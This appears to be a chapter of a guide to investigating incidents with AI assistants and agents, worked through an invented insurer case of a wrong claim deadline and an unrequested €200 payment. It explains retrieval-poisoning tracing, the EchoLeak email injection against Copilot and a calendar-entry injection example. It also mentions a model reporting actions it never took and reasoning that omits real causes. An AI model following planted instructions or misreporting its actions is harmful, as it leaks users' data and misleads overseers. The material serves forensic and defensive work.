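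AttnTrace needs more access because it uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), AttnTrace averages these weights over the most relevant tokens to reduce noise, and tests random parts of the context so that influential texts stand out. Only someone who runs the model can read its attention weights, so the insurer would have to use an open-weight substitute.

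A substitute model shows which passages would have influenced the substitute. That may be enough to identify a text that an attacker wrote to sway any model. It is much less reliable in the insurer's case, where the answer depends on how one particular model weighs two correct passages against a wrong one. Another model might answer 30 days every time. The insurer can use a substitute to shortlist passages, but it should confirm them with removal tests on the original model.

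Asking the assistant which documents it used is not a reliable substitute for this tracing. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and found that the model's explanations missed between 17% and 33% of the texts planted by the PoisonedRAG attack. An attacker can also plant an instruction to cite the wrong document.

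### Searching the store for more planted texts

An attacker may plant several texts for the same question. If the insurer deletes only the one that the model received, the next search may retrieve another. The same study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduces RAGForensics, which looks for the rest in four steps:

1. **Retrieve** the texts closest to the customer's question, five at a time in the experiments.
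2. **Judge** each one. A language model receives the question, the wrong answer and one text, and decides whether the text tries to induce that answer. The prompt tells it to ignore whether the answer is true.
3. **Remove** the texts it blames from the set being searched.
4. **Repeat** the search, so that new texts move up into the empty places, until all the top results pass.

The researchers ran three attacks on three public question sets: Natural Questions (from Google searches), MS-MARCO (from Bing searches) and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining facts from several texts). They planted five texts per question and collected 50 wrong answers for each attack on each set. Two attacks were versions of PoisonedRAG, which adds text resembling the question to a passage that supports a false answer, so that the search finds it. The third attack used an instruction instead of that passage.

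RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. If it examines five harmless texts for each question, a 2.7% rate means it will wrongly flag at least one of them in about one investigation in eight. A person should therefore read each flagged text before anyone deletes it.

Knowing about RAGForensics didn't help attackers much. In one test they added a sentence to the planted text claiming that it would produce the correct answer, and in another they added the correct answer itself. Across both tests, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of harmless ones.

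RAGForensics did much worse against attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. When Baolei Zhang, Haoran Xin and colleagues tested four of these attacks, it missed 61% to 80% of the planted texts on Natural Questions. They attribute this to instructions in the texts that mislead the judging model. Zhang and Xin also led the earlier RAGForensics study, so this is partly a criticism of their own work.

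RAGForensics checks what a text supports, but not whether the answering model relied on it. The insurer runs it on the day 2 snapshot with the customer's question. It flags chunk 18233, and then a page about commercial property insurance, where 90 days is the correct deadline. The second result is a false positive because that page contains no error and wasn't in the customer's request, though it later helps explain where the wrong figure came from.

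### How RAGOrigin scores a text

Zhang, Xin and colleagues developed RAGOrigin to overcome these weaknesses. It first decides how much of the store to examine. It ranks the texts by similarity to the question, gives them to the model five at a time, and checks each time whether the wrong answer returns. It stops when at least half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce that answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, RAGOrigin examines 20 texts.

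It then gives each text three scores:

- **Embedding similarity (ES):** how close the text is to the question in the numbers that the search compares.
- **Semantic correlation (SC):** how well a small substitute model can predict the words of the question after reading the text.
- **Generation characteristic (GC):** how probable the substitute model finds the wrong answer after reading the text and the question.

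The last two are average log probabilities per token. Since the three scores use different scales, RAGOrigin subtracts the average from each and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The total is then

RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3

A text with standardised scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.8 gets an overall score of 1.3. RAGOrigin then clusters the texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treats the high-scoring group as poisoned.

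RAGOrigin's tests covered 15 attacks and seven datasets, including a store of 16.7 million texts. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most about 3% of harmless texts and missed at most about 1% of planted ones. Each investigation took around two seconds on a machine with eight powerful graphics chips and cost at most $0.0004 in hosted-model fees. RAGForensics cost about the same.

RAGOrigin was also tested against planted texts that included harmless material, material aimed at a different question, or character strings designed to lower the scores. On the Natural Questions dataset, it still caught nearly all the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless ones. Results were nearly the same with seven substitute models, the smallest of which had only half a billion weights. This makes sense for texts written to persuade, but it doesn't show that a substitute would work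 equally well on honest mistakes.

RAGOrigin tests each group of texts only once, which would be a problem for the insurer because the customer's request produces the wrong answer in only 35% of replies. There is a 65% chance that the first group would appear harmless and the search would end immediately. Replaying the request ten times per group would reduce that chance to about 1%.

Dividing the texts into two groups also means that one group is always blamed, even if nobody has planted anything, so the insurer should first ask the question without documents. The researchers tested standalone questions, but the insurer's customer had already exchanged four messages with the assistant.

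Someone could also abuse either method by reporting a correct answer as wrong to get the company to delete the document behind it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues recommend having a person check each case.

| Method | Access it needs | What a deployer loses without that access |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | The store and any capable judging model | Nothing, but it doesn't test the model that answered |
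| RAGOrigin | Ordinary output from the answering model, probabilities from a substitute | Little for planted texts, while honest errors are untested |
| TracLLM, ContextCite | The probability of a chosen answer | Precision if it counts replays, or certainty about the original model if it uses a substitute |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | Any direct view of the model that answered |
| RAGCharacter | Ordinary output and the exact request | The test itself, if the text no longer exists |

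### Testing an agent's actions for planted instructions

An agent may read a planted instruction in one step and follow it several steps later. Tools such as PromptLocate search the model's input for planted instructions. They analyze only that text, so a deployer can use them with a closed model, but finding an instruction doesn't show that the agent followed it.

To test that, *CausalArmor* (2026) removes pieces of untrusted text and measures how much each one influenced the agent's next action. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, also vary the user's request. Each time a tool returns text, their system pauses before the next action and compares the agent's behaviour in four conditions:

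1. The user's request with the original text.
2. A fixed test question with the original text. The question asks whether the text tries to control the agent, and if so, which words do it and what action they call for.
3. The same test question after the system has cut those words out.
4. The user's request with the cleaned text.

The system doesn't carry out any of the actions the agent proposes in these tests. If an action appears in the first condition but not in the fourth, it probably depends on the planted words. In one example, a user asks an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to read the user's unread email and forward it. The agent proposes looking up a contact and then creating the event, whether or not the entry contains the instruction. It proposes a third action, reading the unread email, only when the instruction is present.

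AgentSentry is a live defence, but an investigator could run the same comparisons on a saved trace. The method requires the ability to restore the agent's state at each step, but not access to the model's internals. The reported version uses one replay per condition, which is too few for an investigation. If an action appears in half of all runs regardless of the text, there is a 25% chance that it will appear in the first condition but not the fourth.

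In a standard test with 949 attacks on each of three models, none succeeded against AgentSentry. Without a defence, average success rates were 26% to 39%. AgentSentry interfered with two to five of 97 harmless tasks per model and raised the average time for an attacked task from 26 to 50 seconds. On longer tasks, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded against it.

The researchers also designed attacks specifically against AgentSentry. Two of the 19 that worked without a defence still worked with AgentSentry in place. Both planted a false recipient as ordinary data, so AgentSentry had no command to remove. This kind of test can show that an action depends on an instruction, but not whether an email address or a claim deadline is correct.

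### EchoLeak and the records it would have left

In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an outsider to steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a work question, its search could retrieve the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email told the model to put sensitive information from those documents into the address of an image. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out. An attacker could word the instructions as if they were meant for the employee, which helped them get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.

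Aim Security demonstrated the attack, and Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. If someone had used it, the victim's records might have contained the following:

- **The email,** with its sender and arrival time, and a delivery record in the mail system even if someone had deleted the message.
- **The conversation,** if the company kept it. The image address would be the best evidence because it contained the stolen information.
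- **Copilot's audit log,** which might list the email among the items it opened. The logging flaw that Pistachio found that summer is a reason not to treat a missing entry as proof that Copilot never read it.
- **Network logs** of a connection to a Microsoft address. The demonstration sent the image request through a Microsoft service that the software trusted, so it would have looked like normal traffic.

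Microsoft's servers assembled the context window, so the company wouldn't have had a copy. The company could have shown that the email arrived before the answer and that the answer contained a suspicious address, but it couldn't have run the removal test on the original request. After Microsoft's fix, sending a copy of the email to a test account wouldn't have reproduced the theft.

### From the chunk to the person who edited the page

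The insurer has better records for its wrong-deadline incident. The engineers trace chunk 18233 back to its source page and then forward to the answer the customer received. They also look at the ingestion job, the program that splits documents into chunks and adds them to the store.

| Connection | Record | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk to page | Day 2 snapshot | The chunk is the second section of a help page on water damage |
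| Page to editor | Document system's edit history | An editor's account changed "30 days" to "90 days" four days before the answer |
| Page to store | Ingestion job's log | The job created chunk 18233 from that version 20 minutes later |
| Store to answer | Serving log | The application sent the chunk, with the same hash, in the customer's request |

The engineers compare the chunk with the page because ingestion can introduce errors. If a page listed deadlines for household and commercial policies in a table, the program could separate the figures from their headings, and the editor would not be at fault. In this case, the page itself contained the wrong sentence.

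Use of the editor's account doesn't prove that she made the change, so the investigators check the account's login records before they interview her. She says she was updating the page and copied a paragraph from the page on commercial property insurance. The two paragraphs match word for word, including a misplaced comma. RAGForensics found no other suspicious text, and nothing in the chunk addresses the model or repeats a customer's question. An honest mistake is by far the most likely explanation, although an insider who wanted to cause harm could have made the same edit.

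### Finding everyone else who got the wrong deadline

The corrected passage got a new number, so a search of the serving log for the old number, 18233, finds exactly the requests that contained the error. If the software had reused the number, the engineers would have to search by hash.

In the log, 1,050 requests from the nine days contained the chunk. Most were about repairs or plumbers. In 264 cases the assistant stated a deadline for a household claim, and in 94 of those it gave 90 days. That is 36%, close to the rate in the replays. One of the 40 replays without the chunk gave a wrong answer, so about seven of the 264 customers might have received a wrong deadline anyway. The insurer can't tell which seven, and all 94 need a correction.

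The engineers also search the rest of the store for the same mistake, since the editor could have pasted the paragraph into more than one page. They compare every chunk in the day 2 snapshot with the wrong one, looking for exact copies and versions that differ by only a few words, and find no others.

A search for the chunk's number still misses some customers. The application resends earlier messages with each new question, so the model can repeat a wrong answer later in a conversation even if the help page is no longer retrieved. This can happen even after the page is corrected on day 5, if a customer returns to an old chat. The engineers therefore read the rest of all 94 conversations and find 11 more messages in which the assistant repeated the 90-day figure, including two sent after the correction.

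## Establishing what the system did and which settings allowed it

The insurer's assistant gave a customer 90 days to file her claim because of the wrong help page. That page contains nothing about money, and she hadn't asked for any. To find out why she received €200, the engineers have to examine the payment request the model wrote, the check it passed, and the settings behind that check.

These settings are part of the orchestration configuration. An old copy of it is evidence of what the system could do at the time.

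### Settings worth checking

| Setting | What a change can cause | Where its history may be |
|---|---|---|
| Model routing | Another model answers some requests | Gateway settings, model names in the serving log |
| Tool descriptions | The model picks another tool or fills in other values | Application code, saved requests |
| Connected tool servers | New tools appear, or old ones work differently | Server list, the supplier's release notes |
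| Credentials | The software gains or loses access to a system | Login system, records of key changes |
| Spending limits | Larger payments go through | Payment settings, refusals in the log |
| Filters | Text that the filter used to block reaches the customer | Filter versions, supplier's notices |
| Approval steps | The software acts without waiting for a person | Workflow settings, approval records |
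| Schedules | The software acts when nobody has asked it to | Scheduler and its run history |
| Memory | An old conversation affects a new one | Memory store and its backups |

A tool description is text given to the model that explains what a tool does and what information the tool needs. Other companies often run the tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to an application, and they can reword a description without anyone at the insurer changing a setting. AgentDFIR, a small open-source forensics project for AI agents, can list the connected servers and compare them with an earlier list.

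Investigators should read a permission rule itself, because its description may be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for a refund tool, written in Cedar, a language for permissions. The stated requirement is "$500 or less", but the rule allows only amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 would fail.

This rule runs in a policy layer, software that checks each tool call before the tool receives it. AWS lets companies run the layer in a test mode that records decisions without enforcing them. In that mode, the log can show a refusal for a refund that went through, so the mode in use on the day of the incident is also evidence. Permission rules can also change what the model reads. When an agent requests a list of tools, AWS's gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse.

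### Which version was in force

Like a new system prompt, a saved setting may not be in use yet. To establish which version applied at a given minute, an investigator can take four steps:

1. Find every place that can set the value, such as a file, a database or a supplier's website, and learn which one takes priority.
2. Get the last version saved before that minute, from the change history or a backup.
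3. Check when the servers loaded it.
4. Look in the logs for behaviour that only one of the versions would allow.

In the invented case, the payment limit is in a database behind an administration page. The database keeps only the current settings, the time of the last save and the account that made it. The engineers copied all this on day 12, before they blocked payments, because blocking them overwrote the save time. The copy shows that the previous save was made from a claims manager's account at 10:58 UTC, 14 days before the customer's question.

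The nightly backups show which setting the manager changed, because the limit was €50 the night before the save and €200 the night after. The time of the save alone doesn't show this, since the page contains several settings.

Investigators can use the serving log to confirm when the new limit took effect. When the application's check refuses a payment, it returns the refusal to the model as a tool result, which is kept in the log. The log still covered the 18 days before the customer's question. On the day of the change, the check last refused an amount between €50 and €200 at 10:41 and first accepted one at 11:09. It accepted such amounts every day after that, including several on the day the customer wrote.

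### Comparing two versions

A program can list the differences between two settings files in seconds, but some preparation makes the list more reliable. Sorting both files the same way removes differences that are only in the order. Writing out default values matters more, because software fills in any setting a file omits, and an upgrade can change that default while the file stays identical. Passwords and keys can be compared as keyed hashes, which show that a credential changed without exposing it.

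The insurer's backups from before and after the change differ only in the payment limit, the text of a greeting and the phone line's opening hours. Of these, only the limit affects payments.

The engineers then run the payment check on the customer's request with each version. Unlike the model, the check always gives the same result for the same input, so one run per version is enough. It refuses the €200 payment under the old limit and allows it under the new one. They also apply the old limit to the roughly 3,900 goodwill payments made in the 26 days before the block. It would have refused 468 of them, though staff might have approved many of those.

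### What an agent leaves on a disk

The insurer's settings were easy to find because its own engineers had built the system. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert worked out where to find the same kind of evidence in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw runs on the user's computer, takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, and can run commands, edit files and send email.

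Gruber and Hilgert read the software's source code to learn where it might store data. Then, on a virtual Linux machine, they performed one action at a time, starting with the installation, and saved an image of the whole disk after each. A program compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, content or timestamps. After filtering out changes caused by the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked them against what they had typed.

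Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder. The richest source was the session transcript, which has a line for each message, tool call and result. Deleting a conversation in OpenClaw only renames its transcript, so the text stays on the disk. Gruber and Hilgert sorted everything they found into five "planes":

| Plane | What it can show | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and cognition | How the agent arrived at an action | Reasoning text, changes of model |
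| Identity and configuration | What the agent was and what it could do | Settings file, personality files, credentials |
| Knowledge and recall | What information it had stored | Memory notes, user profile, search database |
| Communication | Who wrote to it, and what they could see | Messages, uploaded files |
| Actions and effects | What it did | Tool calls with results, records of scheduled jobs |

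OpenClaw also keeps backups of its settings file, each with the time of its last change. An investigator can approximate the settings at a given minute by taking the newest version from before that minute. Comparing successive backups shows what changed. The runtime logs list the tools available to the model at the start of a run, which can reveal a tool that someone has since removed.

When OpenClaw starts, it deletes any of those logs that are more than 24 hours old, and this limit is fixed in its code. An investigator who restarts the program to look around could destroy them.

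OpenClaw never stores the whole context window. Investigators can recover parts of it from the transcript, which includes the text of any memory file that the agent read or edited. But if the user changed the file in an ordinary text editor, the transcript won't show that change.

Gruber and Hilgert also found that the same action didn't always leave the same traces. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of regular tasks, so a missing scheduled job doesn't prove that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folders, which ordinary code creates, were the same in every run.

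The study covered one version of OpenClaw on one operating system and left out memory and network traffic. OpenClaw changes quickly, so the exact file locations may already be out of date.

### What carries over to company systems

The comparison method works for company systems too. An insurer could run one action in a test copy of its assistant and compare the copy's databases and storage from before and after. The comparison would need to cover every service involved, because a company's application usually runs on several servers. OpenClaw's file names and 24-hour limit don't apply to these systems.

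The warning about the context window applies to company deployments, as the insurer learned when it had to reconstruct one. Transcript labels can also mislead investigators. OpenClaw can start helper agents, and the main agent's instructions appear in a helper's transcript as messages from the "user". In any system where agents instruct each other, an investigator has to trace such a message to its source before blaming a person for it.

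An earlier study shows how little evidence can remain when the software doesn't record its own actions. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) ran three tasks on a Windows machine, each with two agents that exchanged messages. The disk showed that somebody had installed AutoGen, and the network traffic showed encrypted connections to OpenAI. The machine's memory only sometimes contained a model's reply.

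AutoGen's developers had deprecated its logging function by then. Walker and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether prompts after the first came from a person or an agent. Gruber and Hilgert note that the AutoGen study didn't treat reasoning or structured records of actions as categories of evidence, so it may have missed some evidence.

### Reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In OpenClaw's transcripts, this text can explain how the model interpreted a request and why it chose a tool. However, it has two weaknesses as evidence of why an agent did something.

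First, OpenClaw saves only what the model's provider returns. For current Claude and Gemini models, this is a summary, sometimes with an encrypted record that the user can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but an investigator can't see what a summary left out.

Even the full text of the model's reasoning may not show why it gave its answer. Gruber and Hilgert cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers. Investigators have good grounds to run a removal test on any document the reasoning mentions, but a document it leaves out may also have affected the answer.

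The insurer's log contains no reasoning. The engineers could request reasoning summaries during replays, but those would describe the replays, not the model's original answer to the customer.

### Matching actions with the systems that carried them out

A tool call proves only that the model requested an action. To find out what happened, investigators need the records of the system that received the request:

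1. **List the tool calls** in the trace, with their identifiers, times and contents.
2. **Attach each result** to its call. OpenClaw's transcripts and OpenTelemetry's format both give a call and its result the same identifier.
3. **Find the matching entry** in the receiving system, such as a payment ledger or mail server. A shared reference number is best. Otherwise, investigators can match the account, the amount and the time, after correcting for differences between the clocks.
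4. **Repeat the search in reverse,** starting from everything the receiving system did under the assistant's credential.
5. **Mark anything that appears on only one side.**

The combination of records usually suggests what happened:

| Tool call | Result in the log | Receiving system | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Success | Entry | The action happened |
| Yes | Refusal | No entry | The check stopped it |
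| Yes | Error or nothing | Entry | The action happened but the reply got lost, and a retry may have repeated it |
| Yes | Success | No entry | The tool reported success wrongly, or the receiving system's records are incomplete |
| No | Nothing | Entry | The log has a gap, or something else used the credential |
| No | Nothing | No entry, but the assistant told the customer it had acted | The model made it up |

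AgentDFIR automates part of this by comparing an agent's transcript with the operating system's records. It gives each action one of six labels: requested, reported, observed, corroborated, contradicted or unknown. "Reported" means only the model's text mentions the action. "Observed" means the transcript contains a tool call, but the action may still have failed. An action is "corroborated" only when independent records confirm it.

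The insurer's log for day 0 contains 157 payment calls. Of these, 150 have a success result and a matching ledger entry. The check refused the other seven because they exceeded €200, and the ledger has no entries for them. Every goodwill payment in the ledger also appears in the log. The payment system's detailed log for that day no longer exists, so the engineers can't check whether it received any request twice, but the ledger shows only one payment to the customer.

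### What she asked, what the model requested and what the check allowed

For the customer's €200, four records answer four different questions:

| Question | Record | Finding in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user ask? | Her messages | How long she had to file a claim, with no request for money |
| What did the model request? | Tool call | A goodwill payment of €200 |
| What did the policy layer allow? | Result of the check | The payment passed |
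| What happened? | Payment ledger | €200 went to her account |

The third record is the weakest. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article recommends that a policy layer make its decision independently of the model's reasoning and record that decision, the version of the rules it applied, the relevant inputs and any human approval. The insurer's check was independent, but it recorded only that the payment passed, so the engineers had to work out the limit from backups and old refusals.

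An action the user didn't request isn't necessarily a fault. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions by whether the user directly instructed them, the agent interpreted an ambiguous instruction, the agent acted on its own initiative, or the evidence doesn't show which. The customer had described her flooded kitchen but hadn't asked for help with costs, so the payment was the assistant's own initiative. The system prompt permitted it by allowing the assistant to offer goodwill payments to customers in difficulty, without specifying an amount.

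### Finding the faulty step in a long run

An investigator can read two model calls by hand, but an agent that works for an hour may make hundreds, and several agents may share the work. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read the record of a failed run and identify which agent and step caused the failure.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures to their source, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

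GPT-4o then searched the records in three ways: reading the whole record at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole record at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% correct. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the steps where the mistakes occurred.

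The failure records in Who&When contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21% of these failures couldn't be reliably explained from such records. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures that includes the inputs and settings, and measured how much the extra information helped.

| Benchmark | What the model could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
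|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Outputs only | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full record and replays | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Using the full record nearly doubled the method's accuracy in identifying steps, while replays added only three points. This strongly supports saving inputs, although the method named the wrong step two-thirds of the time even with everything available.

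What the logs record also affects whether investigators can find where a failure began. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) simulated agents that chose the wrong customer order or document early on and then processed it without any technical error. With full records, five models found the step where the mistake began in 34% to 97% of cases. When the records kept only fields that fit OpenTelemetry's general conventions, the models still recognised nearly every failure but found its origin in at most 0.5% of cases. When the records left out only the agents' choices, no model found the origin at all.

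They also created pairs of failures with different origins but identical visible records, so no reader could tell them apart. Two of the five models named a single origin every time, even when instructed to check the evidence first. An investigator using such a tool should ask which recorded fact rules out the other steps.

Results on a newer benchmark appear much better. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), has 12,326 failed runs. Its creators introduced one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept those that then failed. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested three general models on 311 of these runs, and the models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them.

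Xu and Gao's audit also shows how misleading such scores can be. In all but one of the 311 runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the introduced error. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was therefore correct 99.7% of the time, even though it ignored what the reasoning contained. Models trained on these runs scored at least 99.7% but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. The general models lost at most nine points, so they weren't relying on the same clue. A company offered a tool with a very high score should test it on failures from its own system.

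People don't always agree on the right answer either. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators agreed almost perfectly on runs that averaged 29 steps, with a kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), but kappa was only 0.67 for coding tasks that averaged 120 steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that allows for more than one view of the same failure.

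Definitions also affect which agent is held responsible for a failure. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the fact-checking agent. Who&When's definition would attribute it to the first agent, if correcting that agent's mistake would have made the run succeed.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) tests a suspected step by rerunning it many times and measuring how the outcomes change, much as the insurer did with retrieved chunks. The paper validates the method on artificial cases with known causes. Replay seems more convincing than a model's assessment of a log, but it requires a safe copy of the tools and their data.

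Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) set aside 12 of 100 failed runs because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes an Amazon system that looks for faults in prompts, tool descriptions and stored documents instead. The system identified the source in 72.7% of 60 artificial failures. It relies heavily on the agent's written reasoning to name the documents the agent used, so it may do worse when the provider returns only a summary of that reasoning.

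A search for the decisive error behind the insurer's payment would probably end at the model's request for €200, because the payment would not have happened without that request. The search would miss the manager's change to the limit, because that change happened two weeks earlier and isn't a step in the run.

### Two faults in one reply

The wrong deadline and the payment came from the same model call, so the engineers use the saved replays to check whether one led to the other. The model requested a goodwill payment in 18 of 40 replays with the full request and in 17 of 40 without the wrong help page. In the full-request replays, it requested a payment in 6 of the 14 replies that contained the wrong deadline and in 12 of the other 26. Neither the help page nor the deadline made a visible difference to payments, though with so few replays the help page could still have a modest effect.

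The payment limit couldn't have affected the deadline because the model never received it. The limit isn't in the rebuilt request, whose hash matches the original's.

The manager tells the investigators that she raised the limit after a storm so that customers with flooded homes could pay for a hotel the same day. She meant to lower it a week later and forgot. The administration page didn't require a second person's approval or an end date. The check ran as configured, so the insurer needs to decide whether one person should be able to quadruple the limit.

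Under the old limit, the customer would probably have received a smaller sum or nothing. In the four days of logs from before the change, the check refused 96 requests for more than €50. In 64 of those cases, the model then submitted a request for €50 or less and the payment went through.

The colleague who corrected the help page on day 5 removed the source of the wrong deadline, but the assistant kept paying customers more than €50 until the engineers blocked payments on day 12.

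## Reporting the findings and asking the provider for the rest

In the invented case, a manager at the insurer drafts a sentence for the customer's file: "The AI misread our help page and paid her by mistake." The evidence doesn't support this. The help page contained the wrong deadline, so the model may have read it correctly, and the payment passed a check that worked as configured. A court or a supervisor could easily challenge the sentence, and anyone who believed it would try to fix the wrong thing.

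### How to word a finding

It helps to limit each sentence to one claim and to label the support behind it.

| Label | What stands behind it | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | A record from the time of the incident | The log contains an answer that gives the customer 90 days |
| Reproduced | Later tests, with their number | The wrong deadline returned in 14 of 40 replays |
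| Inferred | A conclusion from several facts | The help page very probably caused the answer |
| Excluded | A test that counts against another explanation | The model doesn't usually give this deadline without documents |
| Out of reach | Nothing, because the evidence is gone or someone else has it | Whether the version named in the log really produced the answer |

Reports often blur the difference between causes that were ruled out and causes that could not be tested. "We found no evidence that the provider changed the model" could mean that somebody tested for a change, or that nobody was able to. A test may also not rule out a cause completely. The 40 replays without documents are still consistent with overlong deadlines in up to about 7% of answers, so "unlikely" is a better word than "impossible".

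Investigators should choose verbs with the same care. If the log shows a tool call, they can write "the model requested a payment", but "the model decided to compensate her" adds a motive that nobody observed.

The hardest step is using rates from replays to judge what caused one customer's wrong answer. The model gave an overlong deadline in 14 of 40 replays with the bad passage and in 1 of 40 without it. So roughly 13 of every 14 wrong answers given with the passage, or 93%, wouldn't have happened without it. This figure is uncertain, because one wrong answer in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, which would lower the share to about 63%. But when the engineers changed the passage's "90" to "75", the model never answered 90, which makes the higher figure more believable. It seems fair to say that the passage "very probably" caused the customer's wrong answer, as long as the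 report also gives the numbers, since people understand such words differently.

### Three parties, three levels of confidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade findings by how much access the investigator has. They work through every phase of an investigation using a hypothetical case in which a financial adviser's assistant steered clients toward a fraudulent product.

| | Advisory firm | Model provider | Regulator |
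|---|---|---|---|
| Collects | Logs, prompts, customer history, retrieval store, tool and policy-check records | The same kinds of evidence, plus weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserves | A frozen store and hashed traces | Signed copies of weights and data | Transcripts and reported version names |
| Finds | The suspicious stored document doesn't reproduce the steering by itself, and the policy checks ran as configured | A link to poisoned fine-tuning examples | Systematic harm, from a cause it can't locate |
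| Confidence | Medium | High | Low |

The regulator later learns that the provider has already updated the model. The firm files a report that combines its own reconstruction with the provider's evidence and rates its confidence in each claim. The firm has high confidence in the claim that the fine-tuning was poisoned, medium confidence in the path through its deployment, and low confidence in the behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed.

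The case is constructed and the scheme is still untested on real investigations, so the three grades are invented too and don't measure anything. The "high" grade is also debatable because it depends on training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples influenced a behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that these methods provide indicators rather than automatic proof, and that for large models they are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce. The firm is therefore passing on a conclusion it can't check. The provider is blaming its own data, which makes the conclusion more credible than if it had blamed the customer's documents.

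I think a company's access is a better guide to which claims it can test than to how sure it should be of each one. The insurer has only grey-box access, yet it can be nearly certain that the raised payment limit let the €200 through, because the engineers tested the check under both limits. It can say almost nothing about why the model relied on one wrong passage instead of two correct ones. A single confidence rating of "medium" for the whole investigation would be too low for the first claim and too high for the second.

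The paper's list of possible causes is a useful checklist of the alternatives. It includes poisoned training data, hidden backdoors, prompt injection, retrieval poisoning, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions), gradual drift, and a substituted model. It also includes harmful behaviour without an attack, which is probably the right category for the insurer's incident.

### What an incident report should contain

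*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal. It separates what companies should report from what they should keep and give to investigators on request, because full logs contain personal data and trade secrets.

| | In the report | Kept, and shared on request |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or only the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
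| System | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and seed | Training details, change logs and, in severe cases, secure access to the system itself |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, powers and access requirements | What the agent did with it, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how people built the agent, contextual factors from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors from how it handled what it received. For the insurer, the wrong help page is a contextual factor, and the model's use of that page over two correct passages is a cognitive error. Ezell and colleagues stress that "cognitive error" describes behaviour and doesn't imply a human-like mind. The list has no obvious place for a manager who raised a limit and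 forgot to lower it, so the insurer would do well to add a section on people's decisions.

The proposal is untested too, and few companies publish this much. According to IT Brew, the disclosures in Manifold Security's ledger omitted or only partly revealed 92% of the core details about an agent's setup, such as its version, system prompt and reasoning settings. For example, Ezell and colleagues could outline the causes of EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot, from public advisories. But to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning text and the change history of the defences.

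### What to ask the provider for

Only the provider can fill some of these gaps. A good request lists specific records and explains what each would settle.

| Request | What the answer could settle |
|---|---|
| The model version and configuration that served each call | Whether the replays tested the right model |
| Server-side log entries, including the route | Whether the call reached a faulty server |
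| The provider's filter decisions and any instructions it added | Whether the model read or wrote something that the deployer's log doesn't show |
| Known faults and changes in the period | Whether a fault overlaps with the incident |
| The number of similar reports from other customers, without names | Whether the problem is likely to lie in the deployer's own system |

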